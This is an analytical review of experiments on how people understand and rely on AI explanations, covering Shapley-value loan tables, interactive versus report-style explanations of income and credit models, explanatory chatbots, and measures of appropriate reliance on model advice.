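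A project page about the same experiment, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), makes the stronger claim that people who read the detailed version in steps reported about as little load as people who read the summaries. That conflicts with the published abstract, which is the better source. Each of the four randomly assigned groups had only about eight people, too few to settle the matter.

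## A loan-risk table and confidence that fell after a test

Springer asked people about their understanding right after showing them the colored words, when they were likely to say it had improved. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues asked repeatedly, as people tried to use what they had learned. They wanted to know whether people who explore explanations of an AI model also develop the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil had found with zippers and locks.

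### How to read a shaded cell

Participants played a private lender on a fictional lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests. Each row listed facts about one applicant, such as credit history and number of dependents, and the model's predicted risk of a missed payment. The model used seven of these facts. It was a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on each case.

Of the loans in the data, 32% had gone into default, so every prediction starts from a base rate of 32%. The color of a cell shows how that fact about the applicant changed the predicted risk. Red means it raised the risk, blue means it lowered it, and a stronger shade means a larger effect. Users could point at a cell to see the size of its effect. For example, one applicant had three or more dependents, which lowered the risk by 7 percentage points, to 25%. Adding the effects of the other cells in the row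 gives the model's prediction, apart from effects of less than one point, which the researchers left out.

These numbers are Shapley values, a form of feature attribution from game theory. They are easy to misread because they divide a prediction among the inputs even when the inputs act together. Suppose self-employment raises an otherwise average applicant's risk by 4 points and a rural address raises it by 2, but the two together raise it by 20. Counting self-employment first gives it 4 points and the address 16. Counting the address first gives it 2 points and self-employment 18. The Shapley values average the two orders, giving self-employment 11 points and the address 9. A lender who sees "+11" may conclude that self-employment always adds 11 points, when it would add only 4 for an otherwise average applicant.

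Like other estimated attributions, these values are closer to a black-box explanation than a white-box one. The table was also interactive, so users could sort the rows, draw another 16 requests, or invent an applicant and see the model's prediction.

### Five ratings of the same understanding

Chromik and colleagues ran the study in two settings. Forty people from a university mailing list took part in a video call with a supervisor, and 107 crowd workers with university degrees took part alone online. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

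Participants first learned what the seven-point scale meant, then used it to rate their understanding after each stage. A 1 meant knowing which facts the model used and what it predicted, and a 4 meant knowing which facts mattered more than others. A 7 meant knowing how much each value counted and how values combined.

| Stage | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
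| Exploring the shaded table | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing 50 to 100 words on how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Taking an eight-question test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The shaded table raised the online group's average confidence rating by 0.42 points. Writing an account of the model then lowered the supervised group's average by 0.65, but the online group's drop was small and not significant. Taking the test made little difference in either group, but after seeing their results, 67% of the online participants and 45% of the supervised ones lowered their ratings. The online group's final average was 0.69 points lower than before participants saw any explanation.

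### How much had they learned?

In six of the eight test questions, participants saw an applicant and chose the model's prediction from five ranges, such as 61–80%. In the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The online group averaged 2.66 and the supervised group 2.85, so both beat chance by less than one correct answer.

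Even that margin is less impressive than it looks. The model's predictions for the six applicants were 0%, 11%, 29%, 68%, 69% and 100%, so two of them fell between 61% and 80%. Someone who chose that range every time and guessed on the other two questions would average 2.67.

People had still learned something about who was risky, although they could seldom say how risky. Their answers were on average 1.22 ranges away from the right one online and 1.07 under supervision, compared with 1.7 for random guessing and 1.5 for always choosing 61–80%.

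The confidence people gained from exploring the table therefore seems to have been largely unjustified. It's impossible to tell from the study exactly how much was, because nobody took the test before seeing the explanations. Some of the 2.66 correct answers may have come from common sense about credit.

The test also required more knowledge than a rating in the middle of the scale claims. Someone who rates her understanding a 4 claims to know only which facts matter more than others, but to place a prediction within a 20-point range she needs to know roughly how much each fact counts. She could do badly on the test even if her 4 was accurate. So although the earlier ratings were probably too high, the final ones may be too low.

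### Where the wrong ideas came from

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they explored. They looked for rows whose colors broke the pattern, and often copied such a row into the form for invented applicants, then changed one fact at a time. This seems a sensible way to learn about a model. All six discovered that the facts affected each other, but they often misjudged how much.

Some participants turned a few striking rows into an easily remembered rule. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, though this made no sense to them. People who formed such rules sometimes missed another fact that also contributed, such as gender. Others assumed that if two dependents lowered the risk, one must lower it by less. When the model broke this pattern, they called it illogical.

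*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) found a similar habit in interviews with nine people without training in machine learning. Participants usually read correctly what a chart of feature attributions displayed. But when a question couldn't be answered from the chart, they rarely said so and instead made up a plausible rule. Four of the nine thought that the size and sign of a fact's attribution showed how changing that fact would affect the score. The chart doesn't show this, because an attribution describes the applicant's current value, not what would happen at another value.

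In an earlier experiment, Xuan and colleagues found that participants' confidence matched their accuracy for what an explanation stated, but that they were overconfident about what it left unspecified, especially feature importance. This overconfidence may help explain why the online group's ratings stayed high until the results came in, since people who fill in missing information with a plausible rule don't notice that it was missing.

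### Six more minutes, hardly any more correct answers

The supervised group explored the table for 9.8 minutes on average, compared with 3.8 for the online group, but averaged only 0.19 more correct answers. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.20 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The supervised group's answers were significantly closer to the model's predictions, but by only 0.15 of a range.

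In the admissions experiment, by contrast, scores rose roughly in step with the minutes people spent. The loan study is weak evidence that time alone is not enough, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two settings. The online participants all had degrees, whereas half of the supervised participants had only finished high school, and the online group had already spent time studying the unexplained predictions. A random forest is also harder to learn than the linear admissions model, so people may learn less per minute of exploring it.

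The supervised group also spent longer writing about the model than the online group (10.9 minutes, compared with 6.7). Chromik and colleagues think this is why writing lowered only the supervised group's ratings. In their view, explaining a model to yourself corrects overconfidence only if you are willing to put in the effort. Supervision may also have mattered because it is harder to give yourself a 5 after someone has watched you struggle to write 50 words.

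### An illusion or a sensible correction?

Chromik and colleagues conclude that both groups had the illusion of explanatory depth, because their ratings dropped between exploring the table and seeing the results. This seems right for the supervised group, whose ratings fell when people tried to write an explanation, before anyone had marked their answers, as ratings did in the experiments on everyday devices.

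The online group's ratings, by contrast, barely moved until people learned their scores. Anyone who hears that they matched the AI on two or three questions out of eight has good reason to lower their rating. Such a drop implies that the earlier rating was too high, but it can happen without a special illusion about mechanisms, since students who get a bad mark in history might react the same way.

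How far confidence fell depended on how well people had done, as we would expect if they were correcting themselves. Supervised participants with four correct answers did not lower their ratings on average. But online participants lowered theirs even when they got five right, which was nearly twice their group's average score. The researchers told people how many answers they had got right but not how others had done, so someone who had done comparatively well could have thought they had failed.

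People may also change their standard for good understanding. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding of an AI system the same before and after seeing explanations, yet said in conversation that they understood it better. They explained that they had judged themselves by a higher standard once they knew how much there was to know. The loan study's fixed descriptions of ratings 1, 4 and 7 should limit this shift, but someone who has never seen two facts combine can't easily judge how far she is from a 7.

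In the supervised group, 85% of participants agreed that the process had helped them judge their own understanding, as did 69% of the online group.

### Overconfidence about AI in other experiments

Other studies have found the same drop without any explanatory display. In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Elsayed and Verheyen, 2024), students rated their understanding of ChatGPT lower after trying to explain how it works. Reading a cautionary message raised the ratings, which the researchers had not expected.

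People may be less overconfident about algorithms than about human experts. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, asked people to rate their understanding of how a doctor or an algorithm checks skin scans for cancer, and then to explain the process. People overestimated their understanding of the doctor's process more than the algorithm's. In two further experiments, people who saw a simple picture of the diagnosis process rated their understanding of the algorithm about one and a half points higher, on a seven-point scale, than people who didn't. That is more than three times the gain from exploring the loan table.

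Ratings can also stay fairly high when explanations are partly wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compared explanations that varied in correctness. When they were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although people were much worse at predicting the AI's output. Individual ratings correlated with accuracy only among people who had fully correct explanations and predicted well, so ratings were least informative about the people who most needed help.

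### Does exploring make the illusion worse?

Chromik and colleagues gave every participant the interactive table. No comparison group could only read the same shaded rows, so the study can't show whether drawing new samples and inventing applicants changed how overconfident people were.

*Overconfidence without Understanding*, an undated preprint, comes closer to the missing comparison, though its explanations were about general topics and not about a model. Some of its 102 students asked a chatbot four questions and got prepared answers, others received the same texts directly, and a control group got nothing. The chatbot group showed the largest gap between how well they expected to explain the topics and how they rated their explanations afterward. Their explanations were also less accurate than those of the students who received the texts directly. Since the texts were the same, asking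 for them seems to have done some harm. However, the students could not explore anything, so the result may not apply to a tool that responds to changed inputs.

Xuan and colleagues found a more favorable effect of interaction in an experiment with 316 people, which did include a static group. Participants saw a credit model's score explained either by feature attributions or by curves of how the score would change with each input. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

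- The static group got the explanation and a short note on what it meant.
- The second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question and why.
- The third group's chatbot did the same and then supplied another explanation that could answer it.

The test had ten questions, and the chatbots were no longer available. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

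| Condition | Correct, attributions | Correct, curves | Minutes for the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 49.3% | 40.1% | 10.1 |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 61.5% | 49.2% | 15.7 |
| Chatbot that also supplied another explanation | 76.0% | 72.0% | 16.2 |

People who had used the full chatbot did much better on the test but did not rate the explanations significantly easier to understand. So interaction can raise comprehension without inflating ratings, although people were rating how easy the explanations were, not how well they understood the model.

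The test favored the chatbot groups. Anyone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%, well above either static group, and people had learned from the chatbots that this was often the right answer. This doesn't explain the full chatbot group's whole advantage, because that group also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer (80.4%, compared with 67.6% for people given attributions). But the chatbots provided information that the static groups never got. A fixed page listing what each chart can't show might work as well, though the experiment did not test one.

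### Text that makes charts feel clearer

These experiments used a test or a writing task to check what people thought they knew, but *Can AI Help Explain AI?* did not. Its 128 participants looked at seven charts explaining various models, once alone and once with a fixed text beside them. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had written the texts from an image of each chart and some background on the task. Participants then rated the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5.

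The text raised the average rating from 3.61 to 3.96, a gain of 0.35 points. In a validation sample of 63 people, who read texts by the older GPT-4o, the gain was 0.43. The effect was almost the same when the researchers used only the first version each person saw, so it was not due to people comparing the two versions. But it varied a lot between people. In the main sample, 56% gave higher average ratings with the text and 26% gave lower ones.

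The study did not test whether people actually understood. Its researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the texts helped people understand or created an illusion of understanding. The texts plausibly did help, because some of the charts are hard to read without instruction and the texts explained what the colors meant.

But people can find an explanation helpful even if it has no connection to how the AI worked. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether explanations had helped them understand how an AI reached its answer. The ones they found most helpful had been generated independently of that answer. They found the AI's own written reasoning least helpful, calling it helpful in only 56.5% of responses.

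The time results of *Can AI Help Explain AI?* conflict. In the main sample, the median time on a page rose from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds (6.4%) when the text was present, a difference that was not significant in the researchers' model. In the validation sample, it rose from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds (92.2%). The researchers report the discrepancy without explaining it. Both samples used the same questionnaire and charts, but the texts came from different language models, so their length or style may have differed. The study can't establish how much time such a text adds.

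The times in the main sample suggest that many people did not read the texts in full. The text for a chart of a faulty circuit board is about 200 words long, which most people would need more than half a minute to read. The median time on that page, including entering the ratings, was 14.8 seconds, which was 1.2 seconds less than with the chart alone. Yet this chart had the largest gain in self-reported understanding of the seven, at 0.53 points.

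## Choosing questions or reading a full report

Unlike the loan study, an experiment by Mindlin and colleagues included a group that read the explanations without being able to explore them. The researchers offered both groups the same explanations of a model that predicts incomes. One group read them all in a report, and the other got them one at a time by choosing questions from a list.

### Predictions before and after learning

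The model was a random forest that used facts such as occupation, age and investment results to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The experiment had three phases:

1. *Intuition.* Participants predicted whether each of ten people was a high earner, before they had seen any of the model's predictions.
2. *Learning.* In each of ten rounds, participants guessed the model's prediction for one person, saw what it really predicted and then got the explanations. Next, they predicted the model's output for the same person with a few facts changed.
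3. *Final test.* Participants saw the ten people from the first phase again and predicted how the model would classify them, with no explanations on the screen. This is the simulation task.

The list had seven questions. Participants could ask which facts had mattered most or least, how much each fact had counted, and how common each of its values was in the data. They could also ask what would flip the prediction, what would keep it the same, and what would happen if one fact changed. The report answered the same questions in the same order. None of the answers showed the forest's decision trees, so both groups had black-box explanations.

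The first phase measures participants' intuition, which Mindlin and colleagues think the admissions study should have taken into account. A participant who assumes that people with large investment gains are well paid will often agree with the model without learning anything about it.

However, the researchers could have made more use of their own first test. The main analysis compares the two groups' final scores without subtracting each person's starting score, so they used the first test only to check that the groups began level. That check is still useful because they dropped nearly half of the participants after assigning them at random.

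### Higher scores with chosen questions

Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people in the UK and the US through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants. They analyzed the results of 107, of whom 54 had read the report and 53 had chosen questions. The groups' intuition did not differ significantly (p = 0.39). The people who had chosen questions did better in the final test (p = 0.004).

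The researchers adjusted the scores for how hard each case was, so the difference is not a number of correct answers. The published test statistic implies that a random member of the question group would outscore a random report reader about 65% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. For the first test, the figure is close to 50%, where 50% would mean no difference.

Both p-values are consistent with one-sided tests, which can detect an advantage in only one direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.007 for the final scores, which is still fairly strong evidence.

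The question group did not predict the altered cases significantly better during the learning phase, possibly because these cases were very similar to the ones participants had just studied, while the final test required them to remember what they had learned. In an earlier version of the paper, Mindlin and colleagues also mention that report readers often kept their original predictions in the final test. Many of them may have continued to trust their intuition.

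The researchers think that choosing questions makes people process the answers more deeply. That is plausible, but the question group may also have scored higher because they spent more time on the explanations. The paper gives a median of 26 minutes for the whole study and no separate times for the two groups. This omission is important because scores in the admissions experiment rose roughly in step with time. However, people who chose questions could skip whatever didn't interest them, and if they finished sooner than the report readers, their higher scores would be more impressive.

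The conditions favored learning in both groups. In a pilot study with 80 computer science students, the researchers used a diabetes model whose inputs were all numbers. The students struggled to remember the thresholds, and some looked up medical terms online or guessed. The researchers then switched to incomes, where most of the facts are simple categories, and made the practice cases more alike.

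### The 93 people left out

The researchers excluded participants who did not finish, failed every attention check or were unusually fast. As a further check, they added a made-up fact called "Work Life Balance" to each profile, with a random value and no effect on the prediction. The explanations always ranked it as the least important fact, and the researchers excluded anyone who gave it as a reason for their final predictions.

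The paper does not report how many people each rule excluded or which group they came from. The trap is the most worrying rule, because whether people fell for it depended partly on what they had learned. Every report ranked Work Life Balance last, but people in the question group saw that only if they asked. Someone who asked almost nothing would have been more likely to fall for the trap and be excluded, while a report reader who made just as little effort might have noticed the ranking and been kept. This would have removed more of the weakest learners from the question group and raised its average.

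The bias could also be in the opposite direction. If the long report bored some people into quitting, the remaining report readers would be unusually diligent. Assuming the groups started out equal, their almost equal final sizes suggest that they lost similar numbers of people. The similar intuition scores are also reassuring, but they measure knowledge of who earns a lot, while the exclusion rules mostly select for patience. The researchers have published their data, so others could check whether the result holds for everyone who finished.

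### Better scores without higher confidence

The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model, or in how confident they were in their final predictions. In the admissions study, people with interactive explanations scored higher and rated their understanding higher.

The timing of the ratings may explain the difference. Mindlin and colleagues asked for them at the end of the learning phase, before the final test. By then, participants had found out ten times whether they had guessed the model's prediction correctly. The two groups had done about equally well on the altered cases, so neither had reason yet to feel more confident than the other.

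The difference between the two studies' results could also be due to chance. Interactivity raised self-ratings in the admissions study by 0.38 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, judging from the published standard errors. With 107 participants, the income study had at most a 50% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Its result therefore makes a large gain in confidence unlikely, but not a gain like the one in the admissions study.

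### What the best learners asked

Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 highest and 15 lowest scorers on the final test in the question group. The paper calls them the top and bottom 15%, but 15 people are more than a quarter of the group. The highest scorers asked more questions. They typically began by asking which facts mattered most, then asked what would happen if a single fact changed. The lowest scorers more often went straight to single-fact changes and stopped sooner.

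Researchers would have to assign different orders at random to find out whether explanations should start with an overview and then go into detail. Participants chose their own questions, so people who were keener or better at the task may have both asked more and predicted better. The report is also evidence against the idea that the order made the difference. It listed the most important facts first and single-fact changes near the end, yet its readers scored lower, though they may not have read it from top to bottom.

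Asking about individual facts correlated with final scores at 0.51, a strong correlation for this kind of study. However, the earlier version of the paper reports no significant correlation with final scores, except for that of starting scores among report readers. The published version combines two kinds of question into a "feature-specific" category and reports the correlation for that category. Researchers who try several groupings will sometimes find a significant correlation by chance, so this result needs repeating with new participants.

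The best and the weakest learners both rated the answers about single-fact changes least useful, though the best learners used them a lot. Asking users which explanations they like may therefore be a poor way to decide which to offer.

### Free conversation about a fixed explanation

People may have questions that a list of seven leaves out. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) studied free-form conversation instead. Participants thought they were chatting with a computer, but a human expert was writing the answers. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the expert with an AI chatbot.

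The 60 participants came from fields such as business, psychology and chemistry. Each saw a static explanation highlighting the parts of a picture that had most influenced an image classifier, a model that labels pictures. The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups of 20. One group discussed the explanation with a chatbot trained for the purpose, and another discussed it with the ordinary model the chatbot was built from. The third group reread the explanation alone for 15 minutes, about the length of the average conversation.

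Before and after, participants saw pictures that three classifiers had labeled identically, with each classifier's highlights. They had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures, and guessing would be right a third of the time. Someone who understands the highlights should prefer a classifier that relies on the animal over one that relies on the background.

The table averages the published results across the four kinds of highlighting in the study. Participants rated their understanding of the explanation from 1 to 7.

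| Group | Correct choices, before | Correct choices, after | Self-rating, before | Self-rating, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading alone | 45% | 47% | 4.15 | 4.10 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 46% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.70 |
| Trained chatbot | 46% | 67% | 3.90 | 5.20 |

The groups differed significantly in how much they improved on both measures. The rereading group had about as much time, so extra time can't explain the result. But the chatbots also supplied new information. Of the 358 questions people asked, 87 were about basics such as what a deep learning model is, and rereading the page was no substitute for getting an answer. Mindlin and colleagues gave both of their groups access to the same information, so their experiment is a better test of interaction itself.

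The ordinary chatbot raised self-ratings more than half as much as the trained one (0.80 points versus 1.30), but raised the share of correct choices less than half as much (8 percentage points versus 21). Three annotators checked 30 answers from each chatbot and on average judged 28% of the ordinary chatbot's answers factually wrong, compared with 17% of the trained one's. A conversation with an unreliable chatbot may raise people's confidence more than their understanding, though with 20 people per group, this is only suggestive. *SimXAI* (2026) also found that the quality of the conversation matters. It replaced the conversational part of an existing chat system, and over 30 sessions, people answered more questions about explanations correctly with the new version. The study had no static group.

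The kind of highlighting mattered even more than the conversation. With the clearest kind, people chose correctly about 80% of the time from the static explanation alone. With the least clear kind, they started at about 20%, and those who talked to the trained chatbot reached only 44%.

These scores measure how well people could read the highlights, not how well they could predict a model's output. The researchers also chose pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible highlights. They acknowledge that such explanations don't always reflect how a model works or help people choose between models. Trust in the explanations rose by about 0.9 points in the trained chatbot group, but that isn't necessarily good, because conversation can also increase over-reliance.

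### Conclusions an explanation does not support

People can also misread an explanation without realizing that they have anything to ask. The rejected applicant's missed payment counted against her more than her income did. Suppose the landlord truthfully tells her only that she would have been approved if she earned $1,250 more a month. She may conclude that her income was the main problem, because the landlord hasn't told her how much each fact counted.

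Xuan and colleagues measured how often people make this kind of mistake. They showed 200 people in the UK four explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease. Participants judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge one of the statements, and the right answer for the other was "cannot infer".

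| Explanation | Correct about what it states | Correct about what it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction varies with two inputs | 85% | about 24% |
| Chart of each input's overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| A change that would flip the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as an equation or a decision tree | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression coefficients. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%, so for three of the four explanations, people did worse than chance on questions the explanation didn't answer.

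The last row shows the entire computation, making it the fullest white-box explanation of the four. Participants rated it significantly harder to understand than the map or the importance chart. They also rated it less sufficiently detailed, even though it contained more information. This is more direct evidence that seeing a model's internals can feel difficult than anything in the admissions study. But participants rated the explanation, not their own understanding of the model, and the study did not measure mental effort.

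The data from Xuan and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that explanations which are easy to understand are also easier to misread. People recognized the limits of the flip explanation significantly more often than those of the other three. But the model itself was about as hard to use, and people were not significantly better at recognizing its limits than those of the importance chart. Each explanation also had its own statements, so some of the differences may come from the wording.

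Xuan and colleagues found that overconfidence about unstated information was statistically significant for the importance chart and the model itself, but not for the other two explanations.

### A chatbot that corrects the misreading

People shown several explanations that fill each other's gaps may still rely mostly on one. In the interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues put three explanations of a credit model's score side by side on a dashboard. Together, the explanations contained the answer to every question the researchers asked, but participants tended to stick with the one they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already thought. One participant had ranked the inputs by importance using curves that don't show it, and took a matching attribution chart as proof that this method worked. Such habits may help explain why people learned less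 from the full report in the income study.

An ordinary chatbot did not reliably help either. It answered each question with a suitable explanation but never told people why their first interpretation was wrong. After reading about attributions, one participant still preferred to judge importance from the curves.

The researchers therefore drew on work about correcting misconceptions. People give up a false belief more readily if a text identifies the belief, explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative. The full chatbot in their experiment followed this pattern, first pointing out what the explanation on the screen couldn't show and then supplying one that could. The restricted version only pointed out what the explanation couldn't show.

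Each combination of explanation and condition had 51 to 54 of the 316 participants. Their scores differed greatly between the four test questions that the explanation could answer and the six that it could not, a difference that is not visible in their overall scores. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | Answerable, attributions | Unanswerable, attributions | Unanswerable, curves |
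|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

(For attributions, these scores imply overall totals of 44% for the static group and 72% for the full chatbot group. The paper reports totals about five points higher for both, without explaining the difference. The ranking is the same either way.)

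When people had attributions, both chatbots helped about equally with the answerable questions. The full chatbot helped more with the unanswerable ones, beating the restricted version by 16 percentage points for attributions and 26 for curves. Extra time probably doesn't explain the difference, since people spent 7.4 minutes with the full chatbot and 6.4 with the restricted one, and asked about a dozen questions in either case. Seeing an explanation that could answer the question apparently helped people understand why the first one couldn't.

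More than three quarters of the questions people typed were about information missing from the explanation on their screen. The researchers required at least five questions about each of two applicants, so people may have asked some they wouldn't have asked on their own. Even so, a single fixed explanation seems to leave many of its readers' questions unanswered.

Telling people about an explanation's limits can lower their opinion of it. People who used the restricted chatbot with attributions gave the explanation lower ratings for sufficient detail than the static group did, although they had learned more about it. Ratings did not drop this way with the full chatbot, but even its users got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

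## When exploring an explanation does not improve decisions

People who chose their own questions in the income study and people who had the interactive tools in the admissions study became better at predicting the model's output. Neither experiment asked them to make decisions using the model. Exploring an explanation might help a loan officer spot a model's bad recommendations, or it might only make her more willing to accept all of them.

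### Ten loans, with a dashboard or a chatbot

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Each application listed eleven facts, such as income and credit history. Participants first decided alone, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answers. The researchers picked applications so that the model was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot, 20 people without the model were right about 60% of the time.

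The groups, of 61 or 62 people each, differed in how they could explore the reasons for a verdict:

- The control group saw only the verdict.
- The dashboard group could switch between five explanations, including feature attributions, the smallest change that would flip the verdict, and a form for trying out other details.
- A third group got the same explanations from a chatbot with fixed menus.
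- A fourth group's chatbot also compared the model's reasons with the three facts that the user had named as most important to their own first decision.
- The last group could type any question to a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4, which chose an explanation and put it into words. The researchers added this group later, and apparently recruited it separately.

All the explanations were interactive, so the experiment can compare exploring an explanation with getting none, or a chatbot with a dashboard. It can't show whether exploring is better or worse than reading a static explanation.

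### How to measure reliance

If a loan officer and the model agree from the start, her final decision doesn't reveal whether she relied on it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore look at cases where the two initially disagreed. The pair of measures that He and colleagues used comes from earlier work, including *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas.

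Suppose the officer judges 20 applications and disagrees with the model about eight. There are only two possible answers, so either she or the model is right each time. The model is right about five of the eight, and she switches to its answer in four of those. She is right about the other three but keeps her answer in only one.

relative AI reliance = 4 / 5 = 0.80

relative self-reliance = 1 / 3 = 0.33

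The first number is low if she ignores good advice. The second is low if she over-relies, giving up right answers for wrong ones.

She ends up right about five of the eight disputed applications. A colleague who always switches, and so scores 1 and 0, also gets five right, so accuracy alone can't show whether people use advice sensibly. The sum of the two scores is more informative. Someone who switches in a random 75% of disputes will average 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1, and any other rate of random switching gives the same sum. A sum above 1, like the officer's 1.13, suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad. A sum below 1 means the person is more likely to switch when the model is wrong than when it is right.

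*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between what people lose by following advice too often or too rarely and what they lose by failing to tell cases apart.

### More agreement with the model, right or wrong

| Group | Minutes | Correct final decisions | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 22 | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
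| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Menu chatbot | 52 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Menu chatbot with comparison | 45 | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Language-model chatbot | 62 | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.59 |

(The sums are calculated from the published averages.)

People who could explore explanations gave up their own right answers far more often than the control group did, and all four differences in self-reliance were significant. They also switched to the model's right answers somewhat more often, though this increase was significant only for the menu chatbot. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). Every group would have done better by copying the model, which was right 70% of the time.

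Taken at face value, the sums mean that people followed the model more readily when it was wrong. This may be because the model was highly confident in two of its three wrong verdicts, so the explanations probably showed strong support for them.

But with only three wrong verdicts, a typical participant's self-reliance score depends on one or two applications. The paper doesn't explain how it scored people who had none, and counting them as zero would make self-reliance look too low. The control group's figures may reflect a problem of this kind. Its members switched in 31% of disputes overall, but the table implies rates of 35% when the model was right and 43% when it was wrong. The overall rate should normally be between the two. The large gap between the control group and the others is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

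The language-model chatbot did worst, with significantly lower self-reliance than the dashboard. Tiredness may have contributed. Participants earned a flat £4 plus £0.05 for each correct decision, so after an hour they had little reason to keep questioning the model's predictions. Some also asked the chatbot itself whether the applicant was creditworthy. If it agreed with the model, they may have counted that as a second opinion.

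### Did the chatbots improve understanding and trust?

The results section doesn't support the abstract's claim that the chatbot gave people a better understanding and more trust than the dashboard. Self-reported understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the menu chatbots. People with any of these three interfaces rated the system more understandable and predictable than the control group did. The chatbots' ratings were higher than the dashboard's, but not significantly. Ratings of the system's reliability and of general trust in it did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

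He and colleagues also measured objective understanding. They asked participants to name the three facts that had most influenced their decision, then scored how well these matched the model's feature attributions. The language-model group scored significantly lower than the other groups with explanations.

However, the question was about people's own reasons, so someone who understood the model perfectly but thought it gave too much weight to credit history would get a low score. The score measures how far people adopted the model's reasons more than how well they understood them, which may be why it correlated more strongly with agreeing with the model (0.47) than with being right (0.33).

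### An illusion that nobody measured

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations caused over-reliance by creating an illusion of explanatory depth, which Chromik and colleagues had reported for their loan table. The study can't show whether people overrated their understanding, because they rated it only once, at the end, and never had to explain the model or predict its verdicts.

The best evidence for the idea is that people who felt the explanations had improved their understanding were less likely to keep their own right answers (a correlation of −0.29). People who generally trust automation tend both to feel this and to give up their right answers, but that doesn't seem to account for the link. Adjusting for this trust, in a rough calculation from the published correlations, reduces the correlation only to about −0.25.

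But people who rate their understanding highly can be right, and the correlation was just as strong for people whose reasons matched the model's (−0.30). If false confidence were the problem, the correlation should have been weaker for people who understood the model, though the matching score is too flawed to settle this. A simpler explanation is that people find a list of reasons for a verdict persuasive, whether or not they overrate their understanding.

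The trade-off can also occur without exploration. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people given example-based explanations were better at accepting correct advice than people given feature-based ones, but worse at resisting wrong advice than people given no explanation.

### Defendants younger than any the model had seen

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) included static explanations. It also included cases unlike the model's training data, which gave people a better chance to correct the model.

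The study had three tasks, each with 1,296 participants from Mechanical Turk. In the first, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the third, they guessed a person's profession from an online biography. The researchers trained linear models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 for the first two tasks, and only on longer biographies for the third. Each participant then judged ten cases like those in the training data and ten with younger defendants or shorter biographies.

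| Task | People alone, familiar | Model alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar | Model alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The static explanation colored the inputs that counted for or against a prediction. The interactive one also let users change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. It listed the weights as numbers too, so it showed more of the model's internals as well as allowing more exploration. Six groups of 216 people got different combinations of help during practice and the test, and one group got none.

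Interactive explanations did not make people's decisions significantly more accurate than static ones in any task, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. The groups were large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting even a small effect, so this null result is stronger evidence than most. In the profession task, people who could see the model's predictions during the test were generally more accurate than those who couldn't, but the type of explanation made no significant difference.

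Interactive explanations did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions either. On familiar cases in the release task, people who had interactive explanations throughout agreed with the model significantly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Liu and colleagues did not record what people decided before seeing the model's prediction, so the predictions may have misled them, or the same facts may have led both them and the model to the wrong answer.

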